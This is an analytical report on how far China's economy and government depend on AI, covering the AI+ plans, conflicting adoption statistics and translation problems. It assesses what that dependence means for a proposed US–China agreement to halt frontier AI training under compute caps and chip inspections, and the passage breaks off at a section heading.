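# Tracking how far China's economy and state depend on AI, and what it means for a joint halt with the United States

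## Define the halt and the kind of dependence that matters

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence at a given time and the work of building something stronger. Companies in the United States and China do most of that work. Some researchers want the two governments to agree to stop it because they fear that AI far beyond human ability, usually called superintelligence, could escape human control. A halt here means an agreed stop to developing more capable frontier AI.

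Both governments would have to accept the losses a halt causes, and those losses may be growing. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, set out the AI+ initiative, a programme to spread AI through the economy, society and government, with targets for how widely people should use it. In the United States private money has led the way, with $285.9 billion in 2025 according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). If one country comes to depend on AI sooner or more heavily than the other, it may also be the first to find the losses from a halt too great to accept. That depends on what a halt would take away, and much of the AI use that people call dependence would continue under one.

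The two governments are discussing AI, but neither has publicly said that they are discussing a halt. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House expected to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Just before the meeting, Washington had tightened its limits on selling advanced AI chips to China. Nothing announced on either occasion commits anyone to stop training AI models.

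### What a halt would stop

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a detailed agreement for a halt, with fifteen articles and commentary, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation in Berkeley, and concede that neither the US nor the Chinese government is yet worried enough to sign.

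The United States and China would be the first members of the agreement's executive council, and each would hold a veto. Other countries would join over time, with the aim of worldwide membership, and those that stayed out could expect to lose their supply of AI chips. The agreement aims to include every country because leads in AI are short. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcement elsewhere, they estimate that someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, uses a similar figure for the American lead over China, around seven months.

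The halt would limit how many elementary calculations, called floating-point operations or FLOP, a developer could use to train a model. No one could train a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP. Training with between 10^22 and 10^24 would require written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and developers could use only techniques from an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, three times the limit for new models. Between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 by mid-2025, so new models would have to use less computation than many already in service. Existing models could receive at most 10^23 FLOP of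 further training.

Finke points out that a cap on computation does not stop progress by itself, because data and algorithms keep improving. The computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling about threefold a year. If that continued for two years under the cap, a legal run of 10^24 would achieve as much as one of 9 × 10^24 does today, which is more than twice the computation used to train DeepSeek-R1. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research into better general-purpose training methods and better AI chips. Work on particular applications would remain legal, including industrial automation, medical diagnosis and robots for specific tasks, and the agreement's technical body could license larger training runs for uses such as self-driving cars.

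Models already in service could keep running. Companies could keep selling access to them, and nobody could recall open-weight models, because their parameters are public and anyone with the hardware can run them. The halt would interfere more with chips. Any linked group of chips with more computing power than sixteen H100s would have to be in a declared site open to inspection, and governments would have 120 days to find and register all such groups. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Smaller clusters, such as those in universities, might have to move, and their owners would then use them over a network. Chip plants could keep operating under supervision, although the two governments could cap yearly output at enough to replace ageing chips and allow modest growth. If inspectors could not tell permitted work from forbidden training, the operator would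 have to switch off the machines until they could. The halt might therefore interrupt some deployed AI even though its terms allow that AI to keep running.

These terms may not be enough for long. Scher and colleagues wrote them believing that the models of August 2025 could do little to advance AI research by themselves, and they accept that once models can, a halt would have to control the running of models as well as their training. A year later, in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) expected AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement took effect. Scher's list of checks includes monitoring what users ask models to do and requiring chips that run only approved models. A halt signed late would therefore affect ordinary use more than one signed early, and would be more disruptive for that reason alone.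 Some proposals deliberately plan a late halt. Under Plan A, an AI Futures Project proposal summarised in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026), the two countries agree in 2029, pause in 2035 with AI at the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. The basic case below is the earlier, milder halt, which does not restrict models already in use.

### Deployed AI, wider use and stronger models

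A country may depend on AI systems already deployed, such as those that answer callers, screen payments or write code. It may depend on gains still to come as more people and firms use existing models. It may also depend on ever stronger models, if companies and ministries have made plans or taken on debts that pay off only once AI can do things it cannot do now.

People often treat the last two as one thing, AI progress, but a halt would separate them. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) uses the term "capability overhang" for the gap between what AI systems can already do and the value that most people, businesses and countries get from them. As evidence, the company reports that its typical power user consumes seven times as much computing power as its typical user. This evidence is weak because it measures consumption rather than output and comes from the company selling the product.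 Heavy users may also simply have jobs that suit the tool. The gap is still plausible, because firms usually need years to reorganise around a new technology after it first works. They could continue to reorganise during a halt, using models that no longer improved. Chip supply would probably limit this if the two governments used their power to cap production, since every additional user needs computing capacity.

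The first of three example businesses is a factory where cameras and a small vision model pick out faulty circuit boards. A halt on frontier training would hardly affect it, because the model is already in use and may well run on a single machine beside the production line. When the factory changes its product, its engineers can retrain the model with far less than 10^22 FLOP, and research on industrial automation would stay legal. The factory would lose any gains that better general models might have brought in later years, and it might pay more for a replacement chip.

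A company that builds data centres is in a different position, because it depends on new orders. The centres it has finished would keep running during a halt. Orders from laboratories that want to train larger models would end at once, while orders from firms that expect more customers for their existing models might partly survive, up to the number of chips the governments allowed. The builder's losses would depend on the mix of these orders, which it may not know, because the same data centre can be used for training one year and for serving customers the next. The builder could also take on other kinds of construction, but its lenders would still expect repayment on the original dates.

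Under a halt, an AI laboratory could still serve its existing models, as Scher notes of companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, and collect revenue from them, but it could not work on their successors. Scher's informal estimate, which the paper calls speculative, is that total effort on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. Investment might fall too. The industry borrows far more than it earns, and *Sovereign by necessity?* describes the frontier laboratories as commercially fragile and highly dependent on the market's continued confidence. Investors who paid for a share in future models would have to value the company on its present ones, so a laboratory could fail even if it made a profit on every question it answered.

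A national statistic for the "AI industry" may well add the three businesses together, but the halt would affect them very differently. The factory would lose almost nothing, the builder would lose some of its orders, and the laboratory would lose most of its reason for raising capital. The cost of a halt to a country therefore depends much more on how its AI activity divides among these kinds of business than on the total.

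### Adoption, dependence and pause cost

Adoption is the use of AI by a person, firm or office, whether or not anything depends on it. Dependence is the loss that would follow if AI, or further progress in it, went away and people tried substitutes. Adoption can be widespread without any dependence, as when every office in a province installs a chatbot but the clerks go on working as before. By contrast, a single fraud-screening system at a payments clearing house barely adds to a count of users, but its failure could stop a day's trade.

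Financial regulators already have trouble measuring how much firms depend on AI. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors the financial system, reported on a survey of how its members track AI in banks and other financial firms. It found that public indicators mostly measure adoption, which may not match the actual points of weakness, and seldom show whether AI is critical to a firm's core business. Counts that include many small firms can hide what the large ones do, and firms whose business model relies on AI may be less willing to disclose how they use it. To judge whether a system is critical, a regulator has to understand how it fits into the firm's operations, and the FSB doubts that surveys alone can provide that understanding. Judging a Chinese ministry or steelworks from published figures is much harder, because an outsider lacks the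 legal powers that financial supervisors have over the firms they study.

The loss has two parts, usually called sensitivity and vulnerability, terms that come from *Power and Interdependence* (1977) by the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye. Sensitivity is the loss that a change causes before anyone has altered their policies in response, and vulnerability is the loss that remains after they have. In Keohane and Nye's example, two countries that each import 35 per cent of their petroleum look equally sensitive to a rise in its price, but if only one of them can switch to domestic supplies at moderate cost, the other is more vulnerable. They cared about the difference because the party that can adjust more easily has less to lose if the relationship lapses, which gives it more power in bargaining.

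Most of the direct evidence on AI concerns sensitivity. The FSB cites a working paper by Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao, which found that ChatGPT outages coincided with changes in trading volume, the variance of returns and the gap between buying and selling prices. Outages are about the closest thing to an experiment in taking AI away, but they last only hours, and traders who know that the service will soon return have no reason to look for a substitute. Outages can therefore show that people notice the loss of AI, but not how they would fare after a year without it.

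Pause cost is what a country gives up by halting, in output, investment, public services or military strength. It is measured against what would have happened had development continued, so it includes forgone gains as well as losses from today's level. It is smaller than the revenue of the affected businesses, because people, buildings and electricity can be put to other uses. If a halt cancelled 100 billion yuan of data-centre orders and the builders won 60 billion yuan of other orders within the year, the sensitivity would be 100 billion yuan and the vulnerability 40 billion. The lost returns on models that were never trained would be additional, and can only be estimated roughly.

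Vulnerability should matter more than sensitivity to a government deciding whether to sign. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues has no expiry date, and to leave it a country would have to give twelve months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters. Signatories would have time to adjust but little chance of reversing their decision quickly. Sensitivity affects whether the agreement survives its first year, when share prices would have fallen and new jobs would not yet have appeared.

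### The claim under test

The argument that growing dependence endangers a halt can be put in a few symbols. For each country, let B be the benefit of a joint halt, chiefly a lower risk of catastrophe and relief from the fear that the rival will pull ahead. Let C be its pause cost, including the burden of inspection. The window, the period in which a halt is still worth having for both, stays open as long as

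B > C in the United States and B > C in China,

and it shuts as soon as either inequality fails. The claim is that dependence raises C year by year, and that where it rises faster the window shuts first. Gan gives a formal version in which an agreement is supportable while the monitoring it needs costs no more than either country gains from cooperating.

This reasoning is weakest for dependence on deployed AI. A country could run its hospitals and railways on AI and still have a low C, provided the halt left those systems running. Under such a halt, C rises with the country's dependence on getting stronger models and, if chips are scarce, on using AI more widely. Dependence on deployed AI counts fully toward C only if the halt limits deployed AI too.

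B can also change. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a frontrunner and a laggard who choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing. In the model, the smaller the winner's advantage, the less harmful losing control has to be for a mutual pause to be stable, and moderate doubt that superintelligence is possible widens the range in which pausing is rational. So the window could widen while C was rising, if leaders came to fear the technology more or to expect less from winning. Dependence might also raise B, since a state that has put AI into its power grid has more to lose if that AI misbehaves.

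Both quantities also depend on what governments believe. Finke assumes that the signatories hold similar views of the economic benefits of unrestricted development, expecting a substantial and lasting rise in growth. This simplifies the analysis of how agreements end, but it excludes the difference in beliefs that would close the window on one side first. A government that believes its own inflated figures for AI use will also act on them, so bad statistics may raise its leaders' estimate of what a halt would cost without changing the actual cost.

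### Four grades of evidence

Published figures on AI range from slogans to audited accounts, so it helps to sort them into four grades by how much they establish: announced, in use, relied on, and hard to reverse. The tests for each grade differ slightly between AI that is already running and future progress, because people can't use a model that doesn't exist yet but can borrow money on the expectation that it will.

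| Grade | Test for AI already deployed | Test for wider use or stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | A government or firm has published a dated plan, target, budget or contract | The same, for capacity or models still to come |
| In use | A defined group runs the system in its ordinary work over a stated period | Firms or ministries are already spending, building or borrowing on the expectation |
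| Relied on | Output, service or military performance drops when the system stops | Delay or cancellation leads to defaults, dismissals or holes in budgets |
| Hard to reverse | Much of the loss remains after a year of trying substitutes | Much of the loss remains after a year, because the assets, debts or skills have no other use |

"Relied on" corresponds to sensitivity and "hard to reverse" to vulnerability. The one-year period is arbitrary, but it is long enough for a firm to rehire or change supplier and short enough for a government to care.

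A US Census Bureau business survey shows how the lower grades work. Every two weeks, it asks firms whether they now use AI to produce goods and services, and whether they plan to within six months. Reported current use counts as "in use", while plans count only as "announced", even when both appear in the same release.

For the upper grades, the FSB suggests indicators that carry over from banks to other organisations. To find out whether anyone relies on a system, one can look at registers of critical AI services, reports of serious incidents when a supplier failed, and the number of major institutions whose critical operations run on outside AI. Substitutability is harder to measure, but the FSB proposes comparing the price and performance of rival services and counting how many critical services depend on a single provider. A cheap alternative of similar quality suggests low vulnerability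 to losing one supplier, but it is weak evidence of how well an organisation could cope without any AI. Better evidence for that is whether the old way of working still exists, such as whether the factory has kept its human inspectors and whether the ministry could still process its forms by hand.

Each reading gets the highest grade whose test the evidence meets, and keeps that grade until better evidence appears. The grade reflects only the available evidence, so the true dependence may be higher. This matters most where secrecy is the norm. An army that could not fight without AI would have strong reasons to hide that, and the public evidence might never support a grade above "announced".

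## Read Beijing's plans without mistaking targets for results

Much of the public evidence about AI in China consists of government plans, and a plan by itself is graded only "announced", the lowest of the four grades. The main one is the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), usually called the AI+ Opinions. The State Council sent these opinions, which are instructions to lower levels of government, to every province and ministry on 21 August 2025 and published them five days later. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, translated them into English in September.

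### The six fields and the two numbers

The State Council wants AI to spread through six fields. In science and technology, researchers should build scientific models and datasets to speed up discovery. In industry, firms should use AI at every stage from design to operation; this field also includes farming and services. Consumption covers AI phones, connected cars, household robots and companionship apps. People's livelihoods covers teaching, assisted diagnosis and elderly care, while governance includes official paperwork, policing, disaster response and pollution control. Global cooperation mostly means open-source AI, help for poorer countries and a leading role for the United Nations. The State Council also gives instructions on what the six fields will need, including models, data, computing power, skilled people and finance. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the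 economic planning agency, coordinates the work.

Only two of the State Council's targets are numerical. The "penetration rate" of new-generation smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user) should exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. The "intelligent economy" should also be a major source of growth by 2030. By 2035, the Party's older deadline for basically achieving socialist modernisation, China should have fully entered a new stage of intelligent economy and smart society.

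The State Council did not define the penetration rate. It could be a share of people, households, firms or workplaces, and it might count everyone who owns a device or only those who use its AI functions. It also combines agents with hardware, including phones, computers, cars, robots, home appliances and wearables. Suppose that out of 100 adults, 72 own a phone with built-in AI, 15 have given a task to an agent, and 10 fall into both groups. An official could count everyone in either group, report 77 per cent and declare the 2027 target met, or count only the people in both and report 10 per cent.

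In *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, Matt Sheehan asked several people whether the rates apply to the six fields or to the whole economy. Some of them were Chinese and had worked in law or policy, but they gave different answers, and most said the text was unclear. Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, calls the targets borderline impossible but also says that nobody could measure them. Judging how hard the targets are to reach requires a definition of what counts, and that definition is missing if nobody can measure them. The targets are very distant if they mean agents doing real work across the economy, but ordinary phone replacement might meet them if owning a device counts.

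### What the translation changes

The State Council's Chinese original (2025) ends its list of devices and agents with 等应用, roughly "and other applications". CSET's translation omits these words, which makes the open list look closed. CSET also translates the same term, 普及率, as "penetration rate" for 2027 and "adoption rate" for 2030, which makes the measure appear to change.

Translations also differ on jobs. In CSET's version, officials should strengthen the use of AI in assessing employment risks. In the version Sheehan quotes, they should assess the risks that AI applications themselves pose to employment. The rest of the sentence, about steering innovation towards work that creates jobs and reducing the harm to employment, fits Sheehan's version better. Sheehan knew of no higher-level Chinese document that directly addressed unemployment caused by AI, so a reader who relied only on CSET's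 translation could miss an early sign of official worry about the programme's effects.

Paraphrases can also distort the targets. In *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy*, Scott Singer (2025) takes the 2030 target to mean AI applications across 90 per cent of large parts of the economy. The State Council set no such target. China could meet the target as published if nine in ten people carried an AI phone, even if most of its factories worked as before.

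### Call and response

Sheehan describes plans like this as a "call-and-response" between the leadership and everyone below it. The leaders call by prioritising a technology and listing hundreds of things that might advance it. Local officials respond with projects, because they expect better appraisals and faster promotion for doing something visible. Companies and investors follow, hoping for subsidies and favourable rules. These documents are closer to a vague executive order that also reaches mayors, university presidents and venture capitalists than to an American statute, which usually assigns a specific task and funding to a particular agency.

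Sheehan found that, in response to the national AI plan of 2017, a police branch in Beijing spent 2.75 million yuan on software to track people through security cameras, and a development zone in Nanjing put 8 billion yuan into an AI investment fund. Much of this spending was wasteful. Sheehan, who watched both the 2017 plan and the 2015 "Internet+" campaign at the time, still thinks they sped up their industries, but concedes that nobody can fully separate the effect of a policy from growth that was already under way.

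Chongqing, a municipality of provincial rank in the south-west, responded to the AI+ Opinions within four months. The Chongqing government office's *重庆市推动“人工智能+”行动方案* (2025), an action plan for AI+, repeated the undefined rate but set targets of more than 70 per cent by 2026, a year ahead of the national date, and more than 80 per cent by 2027. The city risks little by promising to beat the national target, because nobody can measure the rate. Other parts of the plan have more substance. The city named the offices responsible for each task and told its appraisers to count state firms' research spending on AI as profit, so that managers would not be marked down for it. It gave no budget and hoped for central funds, although the published version is marked as abridged and the omitted text could include a sum. In July 2026, the Chongqing government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026) added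 the national goal of 90 per cent by 2030 and a target of 250 billion yuan for the core industries of the city's intelligent economy.

### Two forecasts and the first fifteen months

Sheehan's bearish case is that local governments and investors have less money to put behind Beijing's plans. Land sales, which used to fund part of local governments' budgets, have collapsed, and government revenue has fallen from about 25 per cent of GDP in 2015 to a projected 19 per cent in 2025. Private investment in Chinese AI companies fell from a peak of about $25 billion in 2021 to $8.6 billion in 2024. Investors also remember the hostile policymaking of 2018 to 2023 and may be slow to back what Beijing recommends next. AI is also harder to adopt than earlier internet services. A restaurant could join a delivery platform in an afternoon, but a manufacturer that wants AI in its production process needs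 skilled staff of its own or a specialised supplier. State-owned firms are the easiest for the Party to mobilise, but few people think of them as quick to adopt new technology.

There are reasons for optimism about the plan. The cities that matter most for AI, such as Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen, also have money, and private investors may have been waiting for a clear signal of state support. China's factories are close to its hardware firms, which helps engineers test and fix robots repeatedly. The plan also gives officials political cover to experiment, and some of what it encourages requires little money. For example, judges could give AI companies more freedom to train on copyrighted work, and agencies could release public data. Sheehan thinks the plan's emphasis on science may matter most, but doesn't know whether policy is what holds that work back.

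Sheehan leans towards the bearish case and expects such plans to have most of their effect within about two years. If AI does spread through the Chinese economy over the next decade, Sheehan would credit an economic recovery, cheaper integration and the persistence of Chinese entrepreneurs ahead of this policy.

Singer, also at Carnegie, goes further and says that the 90 per cent goal will fail. In the Internet+ years, phone payments and food delivery already worked, so companies needed capital only to find customers and build logistics. AI still needs months or years of development in each new setting. A hospital, for example, has to fit it to medical procedures, regulations and existing computer systems before it is much use. Singer expects most AI+ projects to stall before they get that far, because private investors have become cautious and indebted local governments cannot fill the gap.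 The funding evidence is mixed. Singer reports that venture funding for Chinese AI start-ups fell by nearly half in early 2025, but in the data Sheehan used, total investment for the year was level with 2024 and the number of deals rose. Both agree that funding was far below its peak.

By October 2026 there was some evidence of stalled projects. Zhu Yanran, a journalist at the business outlet Yicai, reported in *深化拓展“人工智能+”，国常会最新部署* (2026) that nearly half of AI+ application scenarios had remained at the pilot stage, as Singer's account of integration would predict. ("Scenario" is the official word for a particular use of AI, such as inspecting welds.) The figure implies that slightly more than half had gone further, but without knowing what counts as one scenario, we can't tell whether those successes were large or trivial. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which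 oversees manufacturing and telecoms, responded by publishing more than 1,000 uses it considers valuable, sorted by industry, so that firms would stop repeating one another's experiments.

State money is available, but that does not mean private investors have returned. Zhu lists a 60 billion yuan national AI investment fund among the ministry's measures. That is nearly $9 billion at 2026 exchange rates. By Sheehan's figures, investors put about that much into Chinese AI companies in 2024, though the fund will presumably spend its money over several years.

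The NDRC has announced that AI penetration in China's key industries has passed 80 per cent, according to *China Focus* (2026), published by the state news agency Xinhua on 1 December. This does not mean that China has met its 2027 target early, because the target concerns devices and agents rather than industries. The report also defines neither the industries nor what counts as penetration, so a factory with one AI camera might qualify. Surveys of firms are a better guide to actual use than either percentage.

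It is therefore too early to tell whether Singer's forecast is right. Some evidence supports its explanation of why projects stall, but the 90 per cent goal is not due until 2030, and unless Beijing defines the rate, officials will be able to report success whatever happens. Sheehan's two-year period ends around August 2027.

### The plans that followed

Ministries began turning the AI+ Opinions into sector plans within two weeks. The first was the National Development and Reform Commission and National Energy Administration's *Promoting the High-Quality Development of "Artificial Intelligence+" Energy* (2025). Its targets for 2027 are at least five specialised large models in use in industries such as power grids, coal, and oil and gas, along with ten demonstration projects, 100 typical applications and 100 technical standards. A follow-up in spring 2026 also covered clean electricity for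 data centres, but the only goals given in Xinhua's *China to boost mutual empowerment of AI, energy* (2026) are for clean supply and AI use to improve considerably by 2030.

Manufacturing has the most detailed plan. MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026), which eight central bodies issued, is dated December 2025 and was published the following month. It calls for manufacturers to make deep use of three to five general-purpose large models by 2027. It also calls for 1,000 industrial agents, 100 high-quality datasets, 500 typical applications and 1,000 benchmark enterprises for others to copy by then.

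An outsider can check these numbers more easily than a penetration rate, since it is simpler to confirm that an agent exists. But they count things that the ministries can produce or select. The thousandth agent could appear on schedule even if switching it off would not reduce any factory's output. The eight bodies also told officials to set up metrics for monitoring how firms apply AI, so they fixed the targets before deciding how to track results.

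Other plans vary in how much they commit to. The Chinese Ministry of Education's *"AI + Education" Action Plan* (2026), issued in April with four other central bodies, gives no figures for its 2030 goals, such as an AI education system covering all stages of schooling. MIIT's plan for the software industry aims for AI coding tools and platforms in more than 20,000 major software firms, 100 benchmark agent applications and at least five good open-source projects by 2028.

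The software plan was public by September 2026, when Xinhua's *China looks to AI to sharpen software sector's competitive edge* (2026) reported the same targets, though people often date it to October. The trade site ChinaTechNews presented it as new on 20 October in *National 'AI Plus Software' Blueprint Promoted as China's State Council Accelerates Integration* (2026). The site also dated that month's State Council meeting to a Monday, but Xinhua's *Chinese premier chairs State Council executive meeting* (2026) shows that it took place on Friday 16 October. Anyone who tracks Chinese policy by counting headlines would count this plan twice and wrongly conclude that policy had accelerated.

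On October 9 the Party leadership and the State Council ordered officials to implement AI+ "fully", as Zhang Rui reported in *再提“人工智能+”！国务院最新部署* (2026). A week later the State Council heard a progress report and called for practical applications to drive innovation. Xinhua's account of that meeting gives no penetration rate.

The 15th Five-Year Plan sits above all the sector plans and sets national priorities for 2026 to 2030. It calls for the core industries of the digital economy to grow from 10.5 per cent of GDP in 2024 to 12.5 per cent in 2030, according to *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, a translation by the legal-reform project EUCLERA. To meet that target, the industries' output would have to grow about 3 per cent a year faster than GDP, or roughly 8 per cent a year if GDP grew by 5 per cent.

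This target covers digital industry in general, which under the plan includes telecoms, cloud computing, blockchain, chips and optical components, so planners could meet it with little help from AI. They also labelled the figure "anticipatory", which in Chinese planning means the government expects the result but does not guarantee it. Eight of the plan's twenty main indicators are "binding", including grain capacity, forest cover and carbon intensity, but none of the eight concerns AI or digital industry.

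### What to record from a new plan

Five details help show how much a new plan commits anyone to. A budget matters most for the cost of a pause, because people who have been promised money will lose it if the work stops. An assigned duty identifies the officials who will have to defend the programme, and a deadline sets when to check on them. Penalties for failure give those officials a personal reason to resist a halt, and rewards for success can do the same. The fifth detail, any mention of frontier models or general intelligence, shows instead whether a halt would affect the plan at all.

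| Detail | State Council's AI+ Opinions | MIIT's manufacturing plan | Chongqing's action plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | No sum; a general call for more public and private finance | No new sum; existing channels and the national AI fund | No sum in the abridged text |
| Named duty | NDRC coordinates; nobody answers for the 70 or 90 per cent | Eight bodies jointly; no owner for each task | Named offices for each task |
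| Deadline | 2027, 2030 and 2035 | 2027 | 2026 and 2027 |
| Penalty | None | None | None; a reward for state firms' AI research spending |
| Frontier models or general intelligence | Model architectures, training methods, AI chips and very large computing clusters; general intelligence not mentioned | Training chips, brain-inspired AI and "world models", which simulate an environment | A research institute for general AI |

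The AI+ plan gets the grade "announced". It has dates and targets, but its penetration rate is undefined and so cannot show that any particular group is using AI. Some of the activity around the plan meets the higher "in use" test for future progress, because ministries and firms are already building on the expectation of wider use. Xinhua counts more than 30 national pilot bases, where firms can test AI applications before buying them, and describes one that the company Inspur is building in Jinan for industrial software. None of the plans contains evidence for the grade "relied on".

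A basic halt would leave most of the programme intact, because AI+ is mainly about using existing models. China would have to drop the State Council's calls for better training methods and more advanced AI chips, and a cap on chip production would slow the rest. Nobody has defined the rate used in the headline targets, so Chinese leaders could sign a halt in 2028 and still announce in 2030 that they had reached 90 per cent.

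### Could the plan hide a frontier programme?

All of this would be misleading if Beijing were emphasizing applications to hide a push for artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people across the full range of mental work. Sheehan notes that analysts such as Julian Gewirtz have raised the possibility that Beijing talks about factories and clinics while its real effort goes into that goal. If so, China would depend on stronger models more than its plans suggest, and it would lose more from a halt.

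The State Council's public plan does not mention general intelligence, but this is poor evidence of whether the government has a programme to build it, since the plan would leave out a secret programme too. Sheehan has a better argument, that money, chips, talent and officials' attention are all scarce in China and the Party is directing its largest public push towards applications. This probably does reflect its priorities. But it does not rule out a smaller effort on frontier models, because a few well-supplied laboratories could pursue them without the provincial officials and businesses that AI+ is meant to mobilise.

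Beijing has made part of its frontier AI ambition public. The Five-Year Plan calls for "actively exploring pathways towards general AI" and for a brain-inspired general intelligence system. The usual Chinese term for general AI, 通用人工智能, can mean human-level intelligence or just a model with many uses, so the English phrase may sound more ambitious than the planners intended. The planners committed only to feasibility studies for very large computing clusters.

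The October signals put applications first. Pan Helin, an economist on one of MIIT's expert committees, told Zhang that China should avoid fixating on pure theory and contests over model size, and should let AI improve by solving industry's practical problems. This was his personal view, but it closely matches the State Council's position that applications should drive innovation.

In its public documents, Beijing says it wants stronger models but gives far more attention to spreading the use of those it already has. Based on these documents, its frontier effort also rates as "announced". A larger hidden programme remains possible, and reading more plans will not settle whether one exists. Training frontier models takes large numbers of advanced chips in a few places and a great deal of electricity to run them, so chip deliveries and power connections would be better evidence than anything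 the State Council publishes.

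## Measure use by Chinese firms and households

In 2026 Chinese officials gave two very different rates for AI use in industry. The NDRC put AI penetration in "key industries" above 80 per cent, while MIIT put adoption among larger manufacturers above 30 per cent. The market research company International Data Corporation (IDC) found that the share of industrial firms deploying large models and agents rose from 9.6 per cent in 2024 to 47.5 per cent in 2025. All three sources could be right, because they seem to have counted different firms and may have defined AI use differently.

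### Three rates for industry

The 80 per cent rate is older than the December coverage suggests. Wang Ruomeng, deputy head of the NDRC's innovation and high-technology department, gave it at a press conference on 7 July, according to the state television reporters Zhu Jiang and Zhang Wei (2026) in *我国人工智能相关产业今年增速将超30%*. Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026) repeated the rate on 1 December without updating it. Neither report defines the industries covered or what counts as use, and neither mentions a survey.

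Wang called it the "overall" rate, which also hides differences between sectors. In China Daily's *AI integration improving productivity across sectors* (2025), an interviewer asks Sun Xin, an engineer at a government research institute, why penetration differs so much between sectors. To average them, the NDRC would have to weight them by number of firms, by workers or by sales, and each choice would give a different rate.

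The group behind MIIT's 30 per cent rate is much clearer. It consists of manufacturers "above designated size", which in Chinese statistics means annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan, or about $3 million, so many of these firms are quite small. Wei Wei, who heads the ministry's science and technology department, gave the rate at a Beijing conference in December, according to Global Times' *China's core AI industry exceeds 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026). Wei did not define adoption, so systems much older than chatbots may count.

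The MIIT rate also cannot show any growth during the second half of 2026. People's Daily Online's *AI applications gain momentum as China advances intelligent internet development* (2026) had already reported "exceeded 30 percent" in July. A rate in this form shows only that adoption has passed a round number, so officials can keep repeating it until adoption reaches the next one.

IDC used the narrowest test of the three, counting only firms that had deployed large models or agents. Ma (2025), in *AI powering China's industrial evolution*, reported the result on 18 August 2025, so the "2025" rate describes the middle of that year at the latest. Ma gives no sample size and does not describe the firms that IDC asked. The NDRC published the same numbers eleven days later. In February 2026 the China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), the official internet survey body, reprinted them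 from the NDRC in *第 57 次中国互联网络发展状况统计报告* (2026). Ma, the NDRC and CNNIC all rely on IDC's data, so their agreement does not independently confirm the figure.

IDC's rate is much higher than MIIT's even though it is about a year older, so the difference in dates cannot explain the gap. Every firm that deploys a large model uses AI, so IDC's rate would be the lower one if both bodies had asked the same firms and taken "use" in its ordinary sense. The most likely explanation is that IDC asked bigger firms. A survey by the consultancy Accenture from the same summer weakly supports this. *Fewer Than One in 10 Chinese Firms Translate AI Adoption Into Productivity* (Zhang Yushuo, 2025) reports that 46 per cent of the 163 firms Accenture surveyed used generative AI, and the results it describes are mostly about large companies.

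Differences in who gets counted can produce gaps as wide as these, even if nobody made up any figures. Suppose a town has 100 factories, 20 large and 80 small, and 16 of the large ones and 16 of the small ones use AI. A ministry that counts every factory reports 32 per cent. A research company that interviews all 20 large factories and 20 typical small ones finds 20 users among 40 and reports 50 per cent. A planning official who counts only the large factories reports 80 per cent. Nobody has published enough to show that the three Chinese rates arose this way.

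Of the three figures, MIIT's is the safest guide to how widely Chinese manufacturers use AI, because it is clear which firms it covers. China has roughly half a million manufacturers of that size, so about 150,000 of them use AI in some form.

### The fivefold jump

The rise IDC reports, from 9.6 to 47.5 per cent in about a year, needs a closer look. IDC also found that the share of industrial firms using large models or agents in several areas of their operations rose from 1.7 to 35 per cent. If the samples were comparable, firms that already had large models in 2024 could account for at most 9.6 of those 35 percentage points. At least a quarter of all industrial firms would therefore have gone from having no large models to using them in several areas within about a year.

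That is fast for manufacturers. In *China's AI Implementation Gap* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, wrote that Chinese laboratories were releasing strong models but many companies did not really use them, because the models did poorly at specialised industrial tasks, cost a lot to adapt and were hard to compare with one another. Ding also noted that Chinese firms had been slow to adopt earlier technologies. In 2018 more than 85 per cent of American firms used cloud computing, over twice the Chinese rate.

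In early 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong open-weight model that firms could run on their own machines, and cost quickly became a much smaller obstacle. A company that gave the same chatbot to its design office and its customer service desk could then truthfully report use in two areas. Such a jump in reported deployment is believable if deployment means access to a chatbot, but much harder to believe if it means that firms rebuilt their production around AI.

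*China Gen-AI Market Insights April 2026* (2026), from the newsletter China Innovation Watch, says the jump "warrants scrutiny" but still concludes that Chinese industry is moving from pilots to production much faster than firms elsewhere. IDC's numbers cannot support that conclusion, because a firm can deploy a model without using it in production. According to CNNIC, production accounts for only 24 per cent of the uses of industrial large models, against 33 per cent for research and design and 32 per cent for management.

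### Seven hundred million users, or far fewer

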